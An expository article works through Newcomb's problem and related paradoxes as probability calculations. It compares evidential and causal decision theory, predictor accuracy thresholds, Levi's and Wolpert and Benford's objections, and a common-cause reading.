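# Newcomb's Problem and Similar Paradoxes Treated as Probability Calculations

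## What is Newcomb's problem, and how is it turned into a calculation?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. Someone must choose between two options after a predictor has forecast the choice and set the rewards based on that forecast. Two principles that most people readily follow in ordinary life then lead to opposite choices. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

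Some writers have tried to settle Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles by calculation. They list every way the story could go, give each a probability, and work out what each choice is worth on average. This requires them to state premises that someone relying on intuition alone can leave out.

### The story

A chooser faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can keep the contents of the opaque box alone, which decision theorists call one-boxing, or of both boxes, which they call two-boxing.

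Before she began to deliberate, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. If the predictor expected her to take only the opaque box, it put the million inside. If it expected her to take both, it left that box empty. She knows these rules and she knows that the predictor is very reliable, but she does not know what it forecast in her case. There are four possible payoffs:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
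|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Newcomb himself would take the one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being, according to Wolpert and Benford (2010) in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*. Benford knew this from working with him.

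Nozick made the predictor almost certain to be right. He also closed a loophole by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to decide at random, such as by tossing a coin. Neal adds that the chooser must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Otherwise her reasoning might influence the forecast, which would defeat the purpose of the puzzle.

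### Two arguments

The case for one-boxing is that the predictor has almost certainly foreseen the chooser's decision, so she can expect to get $1,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes only the opaque box. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a record of earlier players, in which nearly all the one-boxers left with $1,000,000 and most of the two-boxers left with $1,000. A chooser who knows this record and cares only about money seems to have every reason to take only the opaque box.

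The case for two-boxing is that the million is already either in the opaque box or not, and the chooser's decision cannot change that. If the million is there, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box brings $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both brings $1,000 and taking only the opaque box brings nothing. Either way, she gets $1,000 more by taking both.

The textbook develops this argument by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the chooser to do well. Whether the box is empty or full, the friend will advise her to take both boxes. The chooser therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would tell her, and she can follow that advice without hearing it, or even without having such a friend.

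Two-boxers expect to end up with $1,000 and still think that taking both boxes is best. Nozick made this point in response to letters from readers, many of whom had thought the two-boxer was trying to outwit the predictor. Martin Gardner printed the response in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column of March 1974. The textbook compares one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer on average than people who fly economy, although buying a business-class ticket makes nobody rich. On this view, the one-boxers did well because the predictor had set them in front of a full box, and they could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

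Nozick reported in 1969 that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people "seem to divide almost evenly" over which choice it is, and that many think the other half "just being silly". Readers' letters to the magazine were less evenly divided. Of the first 148 that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Five proposed some way of cheating. The other 17 rejected the set-up: 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that assuming such a predictor leads to a logical contradiction. People who write to a magazine about a puzzle are hardly a random sample, so the ratio is weak evidence of opinion at large.

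### The method on an ordinary decision

The two-boxer's argument resembles a familiar one that is plainly wrong. A student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass, and also if she is going to fail, so she should not study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with this example, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds numbers to it.

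The calculation starts with utilities, which measure how much she values each outcome. Passing without study is worth 5 to her, passing after study 1, failing without study −2, and failing after study −8. Not studying is therefore 4 points better if she passes and 6 points better if she fails. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Her reasoning applies the principle of dominance, which is to choose the dominant act.

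To check it by calculation, one first lists the propositions that matter, which here are that she studies and that she passes. Each can be true or false, so there are four combinations. One strikes out any combination that the story excludes, though here it excludes none. One then assigns a probability to every combination so that the probabilities sum to 1. This assignment is called a joint distribution.

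The textbook does not give the joint distribution directly. It gives the student's confidence that she will pass if she studies, 0.9, and if she does not, 0.2. These are conditional probabilities. The probability of A conditional on B, written P(A|B), is the probability that A and B are both true divided by the probability of B, provided that B has some chance of being true. To fill in the whole table one also needs the probability that she studies. Suppose, for illustration, that it is one half:

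| Combination | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Studies and passes | 0.45 | 1 |
| Studies and fails | 0.05 | −8 |
| Does not study and passes | 0.10 | 5 |
| Does not study and fails | 0.40 | −2 |

The last step is to compute the expected utility of each act by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by a probability and adding up the products. The student's mistake is to use her overall chance of passing, which is 0.55 on these figures, for both acts. Studying is then worth 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−8) = −3.05, and not studying is worth 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × (−2) = 1.85. Not studying would come out higher with any other single probability too, because its utility is higher whether she passes or fails.

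But her chance of passing differs between the two acts. With the same utilities and the conditional probabilities, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so studying is better. The dominance argument went wrong because it treated passing as independent of what she does.

Whether she should study depends on how much studying raises her chance of passing, which the original reasoning left out. If studying raised that chance from 0.2 to only 0.8, its expected utility would be −0.8, and she would do better not to study.

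### The same steps for the boxes

Newcomb's story raises three matters: which choice the chooser makes, which forecast the predictor made, and whether the million is in the opaque box. Write C1 and C2 for the propositions that she takes one box or two, and F1 and F2 for the propositions that the predictor forecast one or two. With the box full or empty, that makes eight combinations. The rule for filling the box excludes four of them, since the million is there exactly when F1 is true. Four remain, one for each payoff. (With an infallible predictor, the two in which the forecast is wrong would go as well.)

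Neal requires the forecast to be right with the same probability whichever choice the chooser makes, so that P(F1|C1) = P(F2|C2) = r, where r is the predictor's conditional accuracy. This can differ sharply from its overall success rate. If 99 people in 100 took both boxes, a predictor that forecast two boxes for everybody would be right 99 times in 100 but wrong about every one-boxer, so a chooser could not rely on it to reward her for taking one box.

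Writing c for the probability of C1, the joint distribution is:

| Combination | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and F1 | c × r | $1,000,000 |
| C1 and F2 | c × (1 − r) | $0 |
| C2 and F1 | (1 − c) × (1 − r) | $1,001,000 |
| C2 and F2 | (1 − c) × r | $1,000 |

Suppose that r is 0.95 and that each extra dollar is worth as much to the chooser as the last. Weighting the payoffs by the conditional probabilities, as in the student's corrected sum, gives an expected payoff of $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing. Many of the magazine's readers did this kind of calculation, found that one-boxing has the higher expected payoff at any accuracy above 0.5005, and saw no further problem.

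If that is right, the two-boxer has repeated the student's error. The probability that the million is in the box differs between the two acts, so arguing that two-boxing is better whether the box is full or empty has no more force than the student's argument. We can also divide the possibilities into "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". The probabilities of these states are the same whichever act she chooses, but neither act dominates, because one-boxing is far better if the forecast is right and two-boxing is far better if it is wrong.

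### Where the analogy may fail

Nozick had stated this position in his original essay, saying that one should use dominance only when the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act, and otherwise calculate with conditional probabilities. He then rejected it because of cases like the following one, which he retold in Gardner's column.

A man knows that his father was either S or T. S, but not T, carried a gene for a painful disease that kills people in their mid-thirties, and any child of S will inherit the gene. Anyone who inherits it also inherits a tendency to behave like a scholar. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer the academic life whether or not he is going to die young. Choosing graduate school would be evidence that S was his father, so he chooses baseball to make the disease less likely.

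Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree. The conditional probabilities differ between the two careers, just as they differed for the student. But studying helps the student pass, whereas playing baseball would change only the man's estimate of who his father was, not who his father was.

Dominance reasoning requires the states to be independent of the acts, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes two kinds of independence. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning the act leaves the state's probability unchanged, and causally independent if the act has no influence on it. Passing depends on studying in both senses. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the choice, but not probabilistically independent of it. Two theories of rational choice disagree in such cases. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights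 outcomes by their probability conditional on the act, while causal decision theory (CDT) weights them by how likely the act is to bring them about. Both lead the student to study, but in Newcomb's problem, on the usual reading, a follower of EDT takes one box and a follower of CDT takes two.

William Bamberger, an economist whose letter Nozick singled out, stated the causal objection in terms of averages. In his view, the one-boxer compares the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when she should compare what each choice would pay one given person. Nozick agreed that this was the right issue to focus on, but Bamberger's objection leaves open which probabilities to use in calculating that person's expected winnings.

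The example of the man who is unsure who his father is does not settle the matter either. Nozick warned that we cannot decide a difficult case just by pointing to a clear one that resembles it, because whatever makes the case difficult may also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who draws such a parallel has to explain why the difficult case is less clear, without appealing to anything that might change the answer. He made the same demand of the one-boxers, some of whom had written that the problem is really one in which the human moves first and openly.

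Everyone in this dispute can agree on the four payoffs and the value of r, and can check the multiplication. Wolpert and Benford nevertheless think that probability theory resolves the paradox, because they believe the two sides tacitly make incompatible assumptions about the story. Neal thinks that in realistic versions of the story EDT and CDT still give different answers, and that CDT's is correct. Does calculation remove the disagreement over the boxes, or only show where it lies?

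## What does the calculation recommend, and which accuracy does it need?

The corrected sum for the student is an instance of a general formula, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965. In the earlier framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, each state of the world had one probability, whatever the agent did. Jeffrey let the probability vary with the act. As Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, explain, he put a second table beside the table of payoffs, giving the probability of each state conditional on each act. One multiplies the matching cells and adds along the row:

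EU(A) = P(S1|A) × u(A, S1) + P(S2|A) × u(A, S2) + …

Here A is an act, S1, S2 and so on are the possible states, and u(A, S1) is the utility of doing A when S1 obtains. In *Decision*, a later chapter on the theory, Jeffrey calls the result the desirability of A. He treats an act as a proposition that the agent can make true, but the formula applies to any other proposition too. For example, someone can prefer a sunny tomorrow to a rainy one without controlling the weather. So the desirability of an act is how welcome it would be to learn that one was going to do it.

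### The boxes at 90 per cent accuracy

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. Schmidtz and Wright put it at 90 per cent, so that r = 0.9. If half of all choosers take one box, the joint distribution is:

| | F1 (one box forecast) | F2 (two boxes forecast) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (takes one box) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| C2 (takes two boxes) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Dividing each cell by the total of its row gives the conditional probabilities that Jeffrey's formula needs. For a one-boxer the million is there with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, and for a two-boxer with probability 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. The expected payoffs are then:

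- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing is ahead by $799,000.

Dividing the states into right and wrong forecasts leaves these totals unchanged, because it only reorders the four cells. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, describes a resolution that relies on this second division, which he credits to John A. Ferejohn. Neither act dominates under this division, so dominance no longer conflicts with expected utility. But taking both boxes still dominates under the first division. One may ignore that dominance only if conditional probabilities are the right weights, which causal decision theorists deny.

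Brams then argued that the prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs of a Newcomb problem with two choosers. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Schmidtz and Wright use the same sums of money for this game. If the probability that my partner will play as I do is 0.9 whichever way I play, the expected payoff is $900,000 for cooperating and $101,000 for defecting.

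### The break-even point

To find the lowest accuracy at which one-boxing comes out ahead, write m for the million and n for the thousand. One-boxing is worth r × m. Two-boxing is worth n for certain, plus m with probability 1 − r. They are equal when

r × m = n + (1 − r) × m, which gives r = (m + n)/2m.

With Newcomb's amounts, the threshold is 1,001,000/2,000,000 = 0.5005, the figure that the magazine's readers found. At that accuracy, both choices have an expected value of $500,500, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough to favor leaving the transparent box. The threshold is this low because $1,000 is small compared with $1,000,000. It would rise to 0.55 if the transparent box held $100,000, and to 0.95 if it held $900,000. If it held $1,000,000 or more, there would be no reason to leave it behind, even with an infallible predictor.

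The calculation assumes that utility rises in proportion to money. Neal regards this as a convenience, since one can adjust the amounts in the boxes until the differences in utility have the intended ratios. But the assumption does matter for a particular chooser. If someone needs $1,000 for an urgent operation, she might value that $1,000 half as much as the million, and an extra thousand on top of the million at almost nothing. Her break-even accuracy would then be about two thirds.

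The share of people who take one box appears nowhere in the threshold. Suppose that 99 choosers in 100 take one box and that r is still 0.9. The four cells become 0.891, 0.099, 0.001 and 0.009. Dividing each by the total of its row, 0.99 or 0.01, gives 0.9 and 0.1 as before, and the expected payoffs are again $900,000 and $101,000. The share multiplies both cells of a row by the same factor, which the division removes. (If the share is 0 or 1, one row is empty and there is nothing to divide by.)

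The share of people who take one box does affect how often a given forecast comes true. In the even table, nine in ten forecasts of two-boxing are right. When 99 in 100 people take one box, the same predictor forecasts two-boxing for 10.8 per cent of people, but only 0.9 per cent of people are forecast to take both boxes and do so. Only one in twelve of these forecasts therefore comes true, although the predictor is as accurate as before.

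### Right about whom?

All this depends on r, but "the predictor is usually right" could equally well describe the predictor's overall success rate. Levi raised this objection in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975, reprinted 1978). According to Neal, Levi read the accuracy requirement this way and concluded that the problem has no determinate solution, because a high overall success rate does not fix the probabilities in Jeffrey's formula.

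Suppose two predictors forecast choices in a population where 95 people in 100 choose one box. The first predicts one-boxing for everybody without examining anyone. The second examines people and is right about 95 per cent of the one-boxers and 95 per cent of the two-boxers.

| | Always forecasts one box | Equally accurate for both choices |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and F1 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| C1 and F2 | 0 | 0.0475 |
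| C2 and F1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| C2 and F2 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Overall success rate | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected payoff of one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $950,000 |
| Expected payoff of two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $51,000 |

Both predictors are right in 95 of 100 predictions about the same population, but two-boxing has the higher conditional expectation with the first predictor and one-boxing with the second. The first predictor always fills the opaque box, so anyone who takes both boxes gets the money in both. Using 0.95 as that predictor's accuracy for both acts would repeat the student's mistake with her overall chance of passing.

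So Levi was right that the success rate alone does not settle the matter. How much his objection matters depends on how unevenly the population divides between one-boxers and two-boxers. Let the predictor be right about one-boxers with probability r1 and about two-boxers with probability r2. One-boxing then has the higher expectation exactly when r1 + r2 is greater than 1.001, that is, when the probability of the million is more than a thousandth higher for someone who takes one box than for someone who takes two. If the sum is no higher than 1.001, the most accurate predictor possible is right about everyone in the larger group and one in a thousand of the smaller, which is hardly better than always predicting the more popular choice. In a population with 95 per cent one-boxers, the limit is 95.005 per cent, and one-boxing has the higher expectation if the predictor's success rate is above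 that. If people divide evenly, the limit is 50.05 per cent, the same threshold as before.

### From the choice to the forecast, and back

Readers can also misread the predictor's record by reversing a conditional probability, which is how Schmidtz and Wright report Levi's point. "The predictor is right 90 per cent of the time" could naturally mean that 90 per cent of the people forecast to take one box do so, which is P(C1|F1) = 0.9. Jeffrey's formula needs P(F1|C1), and Levi proved that this need not be 0.9 when P(C1|F1) is.

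Di Lavore and Román's *Solving Puzzles in Decision Theory* uses the familiar example of a medical test. The disease affects 5 per cent of people, and the test is positive for 90 per cent of the ill and 40 per cent of the healthy. In a population of 1,000, 45 ill people and 380 healthy people would test positive. A person who tests positive therefore has only about an 11 per cent chance of being ill, even though an ill person has a 90 per cent chance of testing positive.

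Bayes' theorem converts one conditional probability into the other. For the boxes it reads:

P(F1|C1) = P(C1|F1) × P(F1) / P(C1)

where P(C1) = P(C1|F1) × P(F1) + P(C1|F2) × P(F2). The extra ingredient is P(F1), the frequency with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing. Suppose that nine in ten forecasts of either kind come true, and let that frequency vary:

| Share of forecasts that are for one box | Chance of the million for a one-boxer | Chance of the million for a two-boxer | Expected payoff of one-boxing | Expected payoff of two-boxing |
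|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.9989 | 0.9167 | $998,879 | $917,667 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.9991 | $999,989 | $1,000,101 |

In the last row, two-boxing is ahead by $112. The predictor leaves only one opaque box in ten thousand empty, so both groups almost always find the million, and the extra thousand puts two-boxers ahead. Levi's proof allows this reversal, but with Newcomb's amounts it happens only when the predictor's forecasts overwhelmingly favor one choice.

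One might try to avoid the ambiguity by stipulating 90 per cent in both directions. Jeffrey shows that this says too much. In the notation used here, his formula for the odds on one-boxing is:

P(C1)/P(C2) = [P(C1|F1) × P(F1|C2)] / [P(C2|F1) × P(F1|C1)]

With 90 per cent accuracy both ways, the right-hand side is (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 1, so the chooser must regard herself as equally likely to take one box or two. The even table above is the only joint distribution that meets the stipulation. Jeffrey takes this as a reason to doubt that Newcomb problems are properly posed as decisions. Someone who is deliberating expects the probability of each act to change until one of them is close to 1. Ordinarily the probabilities of the states given the acts stay fixed during deliberation, while the reverse probabilities, those of the acts given the states, shift. His objection does not apply to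 a version that stipulates r and leaves the reverse probabilities open.

### What the story intends

Neal replies to Levi that it is natural to require conditional accuracy, because r measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people take one box or two. Schmidtz and Wright call this the standard reading and adopt it because they need it to state the problem in its usual form. The predictor that forecasts one box for everybody supports Neal's reply. It has an excellent record among one-boxers, but it cannot tell one person from another, and nobody who believed it worked that way would find the choice puzzling.

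The original wording, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969), is less explicit. The chooser knows that the being has often predicted her choices correctly and has never, so far as she knows, been wrong about them. It has also often been right about other people in the same situation, many of them similar to her. This leads her to believe that its prediction of her present choice is almost certainly correct. Taken literally, that is a belief about overall correctness, as Levi supposed.

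But this belief is about her own case, so the calculation uses her own probability of taking one box instead of the share of one-boxers in the population. Suppose she is 95 per cent confident that the forecast is right and has not made up her mind. By the same reasoning as for the two predictors, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation unless she is already about 95 per cent sure which choice she will make. If she believed that the predictor always forecasts one-boxing, she would have to think the forecast as likely to be wrong as she was to take both boxes, so she could not be undecided and also almost certain that it was right.

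Neal closes the remaining gap by stipulation. He starts with r as a frequency that an outside observer could establish from past episodes. He then requires that nothing the chooser knows should change her confidence in the forecast, given her choice. She may know that she lives in Paris, has a headache or hated her course on decision theory, and she may feel an initial inclination to take one box, but none of this should make her think the predictor is more or less accurate than r in her case. For realistic scenarios, he allows the probabilities to differ slightly from r, which does not change the ranking if r is well above 0.5005.

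Levi's objection is therefore a reason to state the accuracy as a probability conditional on the choice, which gives the evidential calculation a definite answer. Wolpert and Benford's objection that the story is underspecified goes further, because the forecast and the choice are independent in one of their readings.

### Letting a program do the sum

Once the premises are settled, the calculation is routine enough to leave to a formal language, as the computer scientist Eric Hehner recommends for probability problems generally. *a Probability Perspective* (Hehner, 2010) describes a three-step method of formalising the problem, calculating, and translating the answer back. Hehner wants calculation to replace argument altogether, because even simple problems conceal assumptions. For example, many people miss the difference between being told that at least one of a man's two children is a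 girl, which makes the probability of two girls 1/3, and being told that the older one is a girl, which makes it 1/2.

In a solved exercise, *Newcomb's paradox*, he writes the story as a short program, with money in units of $1,000. For a player who takes both boxes it runs as follows:

1. Set the forecast to one box or two, each with probability 1/2, since the player does not know how the predictor decides.
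2. Put 1,000 units in the opaque box if the forecast is one box, and nothing otherwise.
3. Set the choice to two boxes.
4. Combine these lines with the further information that the forecast matches the choice with probability r.
5. Pay out the contents of the opaque box plus 1.

After the third step, "two boxes forecast, opaque box empty" and "one box forecast, opaque box full" each have probability 1/2. In the fourth step, Hehner multiplies the first by r, because the forecast matches the choice, and the second by 1 − r, because it does not. The products, r/2 and (1 − r)/2, add up to 1/2 instead of 1, so he divides both by 1/2 to get r and 1 − r. The average payout is r × 1 + (1 − r) × 1,001 = 1,001 − 1,000r units. When the third step sets the choice to one box and the last pays out the opaque box alone, the same procedure gives 1,000r. Setting the two results equal gives r = 0.5005 again.

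The result depends on the fair coin in the first line. In *a Probability Perspective*, Hehner denies that such even odds are an assumption, since for him a probability of 1/2 is just another way of writing that there are two possibilities and no information about which is actual. But suppose the player has learned that 95 per cent of forecasts are for one box, and puts that into the first line, with r = 0.95 in the fourth. For a two-boxer the products are now 0.05 × 0.95 and 0.95 × 0.05, which are equal, so the million is there with probability 1/2 and the expected payoff is $501,000. Hehner's formula would have given $51,000. The number in the fourth line is the conditional accuracy only because the coin in the first line is fair, so a reader who wanted to raise Levi's objection would have to raise it against the first line.

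Di Lavore and Román use a similar notation, in which each line of the problem acts on a list of weighted possibilities. They start with four combinations of choice and forecast, each with probability 1/4. They then observe that the forecast equals the choice, which removes the two mismatches, so their predictor never errs. If they next observe that the player takes one box, the payoff is 1,000 units, and if they observe that she takes two, it is 1. They hope that such a language can settle controversies by making the premises explicit, because people who agree on the lines that state a problem should also agree on the answer. For Newcomb's problem, though, they present the last step, observing the player's choice, as what evidential decision theory prescribes. A two-boxer can accept every earlier line and still refuse to evaluate her choice by treating it as an observation.

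### An argument meant to end the debate

William Eckhardt hoped to rule out such a refusal. In *Paradoxes in Probability Theory*, his 2013 book on seven puzzles, he set out to find an incontrovertible argument about the boxes. He claimed to have one for taking only the opaque box, while conceding that people would dispute it.

In *Newcomb's Problem*, Eckhardt restricts what "should" can mean, so that what the player should do depends on probability and not on some wider notion of rationality. He stipulates the values at stake and a few intuitively obvious rules, such as that a player with two options should take the one of greater value. This rule alone favours neither side, because a two-boxer also thinks she is taking the option of greater value. Any argument from the rule to one-boxing therefore needs a further premise about how to value an act, and a defender of causal decision theory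 will want to examine that premise first.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reviewed the book for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. In *Sju paradoxer* (Häggström, 2013), a post that quotes the review, he calls the book a pleasure to read for the thinking it provokes, but finds its solutions "mostly controvertible". This judgment covers Eckhardt's treatment of all seven puzzles, so it does not identify a mistake in the argument about the boxes.

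## Does the story fix a single set of probabilities?

The calculations so far assumed that the story provides one joint distribution, with r as the link between choice and forecast. Wolpert and Benford deny this and argue that one-boxers and two-boxers have read the story as two different games. Each game has one best act, and nobody can play both at once, so the paradox disappears once the storyteller says which game the chooser is in.

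Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Both want the highest expected payoff, but they disagree about which part of the joint distribution the chooser controls.

### Fearful and Realist

Write C for the choice (C1 or C2) and F for the forecast (F1 or F2). A joint distribution over the two splits into factors in either of two ways:

P(C, F) = P(C) × P(F|C)

P(C, F) = P(F) × P(C|F)

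A Bayes net is a diagram of such a split. Each variable is a node with one conditional distribution, and arrows run into the node from the variables that distribution depends on. Fearful draws an arrow from the choice to the forecast, and Realist draws one from the forecast to the choice.

Fearful takes the predictor's accuracy to mean that the predictor fixes P(F|C). The chooser fixes only P(C), the probability that she takes one box (C1) or two (C2). Wolpert and Benford give this game a perfect predictor, so her expected payoff is $1,000,000 × P(C1) + $1,000 × P(C2). This is highest when P(C1) = 1, so she should take one box.

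Realist relies on two other parts of the story: the predictor has already made its forecast, and the chooser does not know it. It concludes that the chooser can one-box with any probability she likes, and that this probability will be the same whichever forecast the predictor made, so P(C1|F1) = P(C1|F2). The predictor fixes only P(F). The expected payoff is then $1,000,000 × P(F1) for one-boxing and $1,001,000 × P(F1) + $1,000 × P(F2) for two-boxing, so two-boxing is $1,000 better at every value of P(F1).

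Wolpert and Benford see no conflict between dominance and expected utility in either game. In Realist's game, both principles favor taking both boxes. In Fearful's game, the forecast depends on the choice, so the dominance argument does not apply. The two principles seem to clash only when someone applies Realist's dominance argument to Fearful's game.

The two ways of factoring are compatible. Wolpert and Benford point out in the revised version of their paper that the same joint distribution can generally have more than one Bayes net. The even table with r = 0.9 is an example. Fearful's factors are P(C1) = 0.5, P(F1|C1) = 0.9 and P(F1|C2) = 0.1. Factoring the table Realist's way gives P(F1) = 0.5, P(C1|F1) = 0.9 and P(C1|F2) = 0.1, and multiplying these out produces the same four cells. The conflict comes from Realist's additional rule that P(C1|F1) and P(C1|F2) must be equal. Three numbers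 fix a joint distribution over four combinations. In Fearful's game the chooser supplies one and the predictor two, but in Realist's game each supplies only one, because the rule removes the third.

### Why nobody can play both games

The appendix to the paper proves that the two games conflict. Suppose that the predictor has a conditional accuracy r above 1/2, as Fearful assumes, and that the chooser takes one box with probability c. The joint distribution is:

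| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | c × r | (1 − c) × (1 − r) |
| F2 | c × (1 − r) | (1 − c) × r |

Now add Realist's rule. If c is strictly between 0 and 1, both forecasts have some chance of occurring, and the rule requires the odds of C1 against C2 to be the same in both rows. Cross-multiplying gives

c × r × (1 − c) × r = c × (1 − r) × (1 − c) × (1 − r).

If c is neither 0 nor 1, then c and 1 − c cancel, which leaves r² = (1 − r)². That is true only if r = 1/2, but r is above 1/2. So c must be 0 or 1.

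If the predictor is better than a coin toss, Realist's rule holds only for a chooser who is certain to take one box or certain to take two. This contradicts Realist's belief that she can pick any probability. Wolpert and Benford add that one-boxing is the better of these two options when the predictor is perfect, so a chooser who had to satisfy both readings would take one box, as Fearful recommends.

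A shorter proof uses the fact that probabilistic independence is symmetric. If learning the forecast does not change the probability of the choice, learning the choice does not change the probability of the forecast. In Realist's game, therefore, P(F1|C1) = P(F1) and P(F2|C2) = P(F2), provided both choices have nonzero probability. The predictor's accuracy rates for one-boxers and two-boxers then add up to 1. If it forecasts one-boxing 70 per cent of the time, it correctly forecasts 70 per cent of one-boxers and 30 per cent of two-boxers, which is no better than forecasting at random in the same proportions.

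The evidential calculation favors one-boxing only when these two accuracies add up to more than 1.001. Taking both boxes is therefore the better choice in Realist's game by Jeffrey's formula, so followers of EDT and CDT would agree.

Someone might still hope for a third game that combines the two. The revised paper looks for one in a framework that Wolpert developed while studying the limits of prediction. In this framework, a player's move is a set of joint distributions, namely all those that agree with whatever the player has fixed. A game is proper if every combination of moves leaves exactly one joint distribution. If some combination leaves none, the players are not free to move independently, and a description that treats them as free contradicts itself. Wolpert and Benford try three combinations:

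- Both sides have the moves of both games. This fails because, if the predictor makes itself perfect, the chooser's probability of one-boxing determines P(F), which Realist says is up to the predictor.
- The chooser has Fearful's moves and the predictor has Realist's. This is a proper game, but it is Realist's game again.
- The chooser has Realist's moves and the predictor has Fearful's. This fails by the proof above. For example, if the chooser takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast, the predictor cannot be perfect.

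They conclude that the story has to mean either Fearful's game or Realist's. Since it does not specify which, they call Newcomb's question "not properly posed".

### A prediction made after the choice

Because this argument does not involve time, Wolpert and Benford infer that the paradox and their resolution would be the same if the predictor made its "prediction" after the choice. It could use evidence from a later time or watch the chooser. Fearful would then worry that the predictor can see what she does, whereas Realist would believe she can hide her choice so well that the predictor has to guess. Wolpert and Benford think this version makes the difference between the two sets of assumptions starker, but they do not use it to argue for either.

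The reversed version also shows how much Realist differs from an ordinary two-boxer. An ordinary two-boxer cares about the order of events, because she argues that the million is already either in the box or not when she chooses. If the predictor filled the box after watching her choose, she would not deny that it had seen her choice. She would take only that box, because her choice would determine what went into it.

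Yet the joint distribution of choice and forecast can be the same in both versions. If the right choice differs between them, the reason must be something that the four probabilities leave out. Wolpert and Benford consider it a strength that their analysis does not need the disputed notion of causality. A two-boxer can reply that they have replaced her premise, that the choice does not affect the boxes' contents, with a claim about probabilities that she never made.

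### Is the predictor's accuracy irrelevant?

Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a "red herring" because Fearful's and Realist's games conflict at almost any accuracy. This is algebraically correct, and r = 1/2 is the only exception. But in their abstract they make the broader claim that accuracy is irrelevant, which does not follow from the conflict.

What Fearful should do still depends on r, the predictor's accuracy. Wolpert and Benford acknowledge this in the revised paper, where they recommend one-boxing in Fearful's game provided that the predictor is accurate enough. With Newcomb's amounts, r must be above 0.5005. If r is 0.5003, one-boxing in Fearful's game is worth $500,300 on average and two-boxing $500,700. Two-boxing is then the better choice in both games, so there is no paradox to resolve even though the games are still incompatible.

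The revised paper says that the chooser's utilities are also irrelevant, because they don't appear in the proof. The same reply applies, since if the transparent box held $2,000,000, Fearful and Realist would both take it, even though their assumptions would conflict as much as before. Incompatible assumptions create a paradox only when they lead to different acts, which depends on both the prediction's accuracy and the amounts in the boxes.

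### A common cause

Neal rejects the claim that the story is incompletely specified. He objects that Realist's reading discards the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. Two-boxers do not usually deny that skill, since they expect the opaque box to be empty.

To reach her conclusion, Realist goes from "my choice does not influence the forecast" to "my choice and the forecast are probabilistically independent", a step she need not take. Wolpert and Benford make this step look harmless by using a net with only two nodes. Their net for Realist has no arrow between choice and forecast, and they call the two variables "causally independent". In a two-node net, leaving out the arrow does make the variables probabilistically independent. But if a third variable influences both, the two can be correlated even though neither influences the other. In Nozick's example of the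 man who is unsure who his father was, a gene influences both the man's career and his disease.

Here is how this could work for the boxes. Suppose that half of all choosers are cautious and half are bold. Nine in ten cautious people take one box, and nine in ten bold people take two. The predictor examines everyone beforehand and forecasts one-boxing for nine in ten of the cautious people and one in ten of the bold. Within each group, the forecast is unrelated to what a person later does. The joint distribution is:

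| | Cautious | Bold | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 and F1 | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| C1 and F2 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| C2 and F1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| C2 and F2 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.41 |

The predictor is right about 0.41/0.50 = 82 per cent of one-boxers and the same share of two-boxers. At these conditional probabilities, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000. The net for this case has arrows from temperament to choice and from temperament to forecast, but none between choice and forecast. The predictor can therefore have real skill and fill the box first without the choice affecting the contents, so the story does not force anyone to give up either the predictor's skill or the causal independence of the contents.

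Wolpert and Benford are right that two variables allow only two ways of factoring the joint distribution. But that does not show there are only two ways to understand the story, which has room for more variables. It is natural to suppose that when the predictor examines the chooser, it learns something about her that bears on her later choice.

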